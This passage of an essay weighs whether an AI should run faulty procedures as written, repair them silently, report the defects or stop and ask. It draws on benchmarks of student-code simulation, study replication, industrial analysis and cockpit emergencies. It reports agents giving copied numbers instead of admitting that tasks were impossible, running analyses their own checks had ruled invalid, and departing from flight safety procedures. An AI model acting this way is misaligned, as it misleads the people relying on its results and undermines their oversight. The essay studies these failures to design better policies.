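The model also has to estimate *p* and *r*, and its estimates may be overconfident. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance that a defect is real when the true chance is 47 percent. It will choose to repair the defect, and if it does so silently, the expected loss is 62.4 instead of the 28 it estimated. If it reports the repair, the expected loss is 14.5 instead of 7.6. Reporting therefore also limits the damage from poor estimates, which may be a better reason to report than any of the figures in the table.

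The downsides of reporting aren't fixed either, since too many reports raise *s* for later defects. Someone who never reads reports spends no time on them but gets no protection from them.

The calculation uses the same *s* for both kinds of report, though a user can check a literal result against the text more easily than a repaired one. This could favour run-and-report in close cases. For the likely defect, however, run-and-report would match repair-and-report only if its reports prevented about 94 percent of the loss, instead of 80 percent.

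The calculation covers a single run by a model that follows its chosen policy exactly. It leaves out the harm from keeping faulty pseudocode in use after a silent repair, and the chance that the model repairs a step while trying to run it as written. It also assumes that all losses fall on the user, though the person harmed may be a student or patient who never sees the report.

### Seven tasks

The relative size of these downsides varies enough between tasks to change the policy. The table's choices are judgements based on the calculation, and the downsides could easily be different for a particular job.

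| Task | What matters most | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing or grading a student's code | The teacher wants to see the effect of the mistake | Run-and-report |
| Replicating a study | A repair can hide the fact that the published steps don't give the published result | Run-and-report for the analysis, repair-and-report for file paths and missing software |
| Migrating old code | Other software may rely on the old behaviour | Keep the behaviour and report the defect |
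| An unattended data pipeline | Errors spread before anyone reads a report | Hold the output and alert someone |
| A regulated procedure | Only certain people may change the steps | Run-and-report, or stop first if a step could do harm |
| An irreversible action | A later report can't reduce the loss | Stop and ask |
| A casual request with a typo | A report costs more than it saves | Silent repair |

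### Students' code

When a teacher asks what a student's program does, the faulty output is the right answer, so running the program as written does no harm and *L* is zero. Even a technically correct repair would not show what the student's program does, so *r* is also zero and a repair always loses *K*.

Current general-purpose models seem able to do this work, but some specialised coding models may not be. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about short Python programs and told them to answer like a student with a particular misconception. One program checks that a list isn't empty and that its first item is 1. Given an empty list, Python stops after the first condition fails, and the program prints "safe". A student who thinks Python always checks both conditions would expect an error.

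The six models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave the student's answer to 85 to 97 percent of the questions. Qwen3-Coder 30B did so for only 45 percent, compared with 87 percent for the general version of Qwen3 30B. In most of the other cases, Qwen3-Coder gave the correct output, and its reasoning started with the misconception and then switched to solving the problem.

Yeltekin attributes this to coding models being trained on large amounts of correct code. The evidence is mixed, though, because in the smallest pair of models, the coding version followed the misconceptions more often than the general one, 53 percent of the time compared with 38 percent. These misconceptions are also about how Python works, while a buggy routine has a mistake in its text. Still, a teacher who can choose should probably use a large general model and test it on a program with a known mistake.

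Yeltekin's results also suggest that a model could explain the student's mistake in its report. Given a question and the wrong answer, the Anthropic and OpenAI models correctly described the misconception in 85 to 92 percent of cases.

### Published studies

Replication often requires both policies at once. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 published papers. The code often relied on missing software packages or on folders that existed only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, fixed every such problem without help and got 93.4 percent of 221 tasks right. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, couldn't fix many of them and got 62.1 percent right.

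Correcting a folder name doesn't normally change the analysis, so an agent can reasonably make such repairs as long as it lists them. Correcting a statistical step, however, can change the result. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.18, but its code gives 0.12. An agent could drop some participants or adjust for different variables until it got 0.18, and nobody would learn that the published code doesn't produce the published result. Alizadeh and colleagues say an agent should report such a difference.

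Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the agents to explore other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the paper's. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. With this prompt, the agents often gave numbers taken from the paper instead, and accuracy on these tasks fell from 100 to 70 percent for Claude Code and from 90 to 60 percent for Codex.

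The prompt may not have caused Claude Code's drop. The agents also had the published paper in this test, and Claude Code scored only 63.3 percent on the same tasks in a separate test with the paper but without the prompt. Codex scored 90 percent with the paper alone, so the prompt seems to have affected it. With only ten tasks, these differences are imprecise. But a researcher who wants an independent check should probably withhold the published results from the agent until it has finished.

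### Old code

In code migration, the old program's behaviour is the standard. Mahmud and colleagues judged every updated PHP file against what the original file did, and they measured how far a model had modernised the code separately from whether it had preserved the code's behaviour. They also distinguished changes that a newer version of PHP required from optional ones.

A team can organise its own work the same way, migrating the code with its defects intact and correcting them later in a separate change. If something then breaks, the team can tell whether the migration or the correction caused it. During the migration, the model only has to report suspected defects.

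### Work that nobody is watching

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects, processes and passes on data, often overnight. If nobody reads its log for a month, a report can't prevent any of that month's losses, so *s* is close to 1. Suppose the likely defect from the first table would cause a loss of 100 every night. Over 30 nights, the expected loss is 2,700 from running the pseudocode as written and 840 from silently repairing it. Holding back the output and alerting someone might make one delivery late.

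This policy depends on the agent stopping when it finds a problem, and agents are often bad at that. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks in which later steps are valid only if earlier checks succeed. For example, a capability index measures how well a factory process stays within its limits, but the index means little if the process is unstable. An agent that finds instability should investigate the cause before it calculates the index.

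The researchers made paired versions of many decisions, with the same task and the same point in the work but different data. In one version the data allowed the agent to continue, and in the other the data required the agent to stop or change course. The models chose correctly 92 percent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 percent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the agent had already recorded a correct result showing that the next analysis was invalid, but ran it anyway.

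The 19 percent comes from a strict rule that counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Human experts therefore reviewed a sample of the reports and estimated that, in cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, 47 percent of the reports acted on invalid evidence (range 31 to 61 percent). This error rate is lower than the strict score suggests, but still far too high for an unsupervised pipeline.

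The procedures in DMAIC-Bench were sound and the problems were in the data, but an agent that continues after its own check has failed may well also continue after noticing a faulty step. Enforcing the stopping rule in ordinary software is safer when the software can withhold something the next step needs, such as a file or permission to publish. As Peng and colleagues point out, though, software can't prevent an invalid analysis of data the agent already has.

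### Regulated procedures

In some industries, the law restricts who may change a procedure. US drug manufacturing rules, published on the government's eCFR site, require staff to follow written production procedures. A quality control unit must approve any change to those procedures, and any deviation must be "recorded and justified." A model that silently corrected a step would make an unapproved, unrecorded change, even if the correction was right.

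The rules do allow some judgement. A manufacturer may exceed a time limit for a stage of production if this doesn't compromise the drug's quality, but it has to justify and document the decision. The rules also require a second person to verify some calculations, such as a batch's yield when staff calculate it by hand. If the second person follows the written formula and the first silently corrected it, their figures won't match.

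Following a faulty procedure can also do harm. If a step seems likely to spoil a batch of medicine, the model should stop before running it and refer it to the quality control unit. Running a step as written and reporting the problem suits steps that look odd but harmless, such as the clinic's second insurance check.

Emergencies may leave no time for approval. The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets a pilot depart from US flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but the pilot must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. This amounts to repair-and-report, but a model acting as an assistant doesn't have the legal responsibility that a pilot has for the aircraft, and the evidence so far gives little reason to trust it with the same freedom.

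*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as copilots in a simulated cockpit. The 73 tasks covered emergencies such as fires and engine failures in two types of light aircraft, and the correct procedures came from each manufacturer's handbook. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72.6 percent of its runs without breaking a safety rule.

The researchers read the reasoning in 557 failed runs by four models. In 39.1 percent of them, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook. Many of these reasons sounded sensible:

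- In an electrical fire, the handbook says to keep the cabin vents closed until the fire is out. All four models opened them in some runs while the fire warning was still on, in order to clear the smoke.
- In an engine fire, the handbook for the twin-engine aircraft says to open the cowl flap, which controls airflow around the engine. Three models closed it to starve the fire of air, and Qwen3.7-Max did so in 11 of its 12 runs.

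The models didn't have the handbook, however. The prompt told them to recall the procedure from memory and not to ask the captain questions, so no model read a step and then overruled it. Many of the departures may have been guesses by models that didn't remember the step. Supplying the handbook would probably prevent some of them.

The shared reasons still matter for silent repair because they show that several models can find the same wrong correction convincing, so asking a second model to check a repair may not help much. A more capable model didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 percent of its runs on the 20 tasks associated with these shared reasons, compared with 80 percent on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard.

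### Actions that can't be undone

When nobody can undo an action, *s* is close to 1. For the doubtful defect, this raises the expected loss from run-and-report from 11.4 to 49, and from repair-and-report from 14.5 to 64.4. The loss from asking a question is 10, much lower than either.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent prepare the action, state exactly what it will change, and then ask for explicit approval. For the audiobook skill, the agent could list the original recordings it is about to delete. A vague "Are you sure?" gives the user nothing to check and is easy to approve without thinking.

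If information is missing, the agent should ask for it rather than guess. When a user says "give Sarah a bonus," for example, the agent should ask which Sarah and how much. The equivalent question for the scores routine is "Should the last score count?"

*Designing for Doubt* also argues that the organisation, not the model, should decide which actions are serious enough to need approval, and attach the rule to particular tools. An agent then has to ask before using the delete tool even if it sees nothing wrong with the procedure. This protects the user from defects the model has missed, which no policy for suspected defects can do.

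Asking too often is also a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, says an agent should flag a high-stakes action and seek confirmation if nothing in the request shows that the user has considered the consequences. But it warns against teaching agents to refuse whenever an instruction is unexpected. If the audiobook skill had included the instruction "delete the originals, which are temporary copies", and the agent could confirm that they were, the agent would have little reason to stop.

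### Instructions that set a policy

A prompt's author usually knows more about these costs than the model does, and can state the policy in a sentence or two.

| Policy | Sample instruction |
|---|---|
| Running as written | "Follow these steps exactly, even where they look wrong. Return only the result. If you can't carry out a step, stop and name it." |
| Silent repair | "Correct misspelled names and missing punctuation without telling me. Don't change anything else." |
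| Run-and-report | "Follow these steps exactly. After the result, tell me about any step that looks wrong and would change the result. Say where it is and what difference it makes." |
| Repair-and-report | "If a step looks wrong, use your best correction. List each line you changed and give the result of the original steps too." |
| Stop and ask | "Before you delete, send or overwrite anything, tell me exactly what will change and wait for my approval." |

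The instruction for silent repair lists the permitted corrections so that the model doesn't have to judge which corrections are obvious. The run-and-report instruction covers only defects that would change the result, to limit false alarms.

Instructions like these work better on some models than others. Peng and colleagues added a message saying that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing with invalid data would earn no credit. With the message, GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 79 percent of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course, up from 23 percent. But in cases where it should have continued, its accuracy fell from 82 to 67 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23 percent in the cases where it should have stopped or changed course.

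In a follow-up on 32 tasks, the researchers instead stated the rules for when each analysis was valid. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on those decisions by 25 points, to 44 percent, and hardly affected its decisions to continue. But GPT-6 Astra's score for continuing when it should fell by 42 points. Prompt authors should test an instruction on both sound and faulty copies of the procedure, because an instruction that makes a model catch every mistake may also make it stop when nothing is wrong.

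Explaining why a rule matters may also help. In a small test on genetics tasks, three OpenAI models made 20 of 24 stopping decisions correctly when the prompt explained the consequences of a failed check, and 17 of 24 when it gave only the thresholds. All of the difference came from tasks on one of the two kinds of genetic analysis.

An author can also combine policies, since a single procedure may contain a typo, a doubtful loop and a step that sends an email. For a routine that calculates averages and then writes to parents, the whole instruction could be:

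> Correct misspelled names without telling me. Follow everything else as written, and tell me if a step looks wrong and would change an average. Show me the letters before you send them, because I can't take them back.
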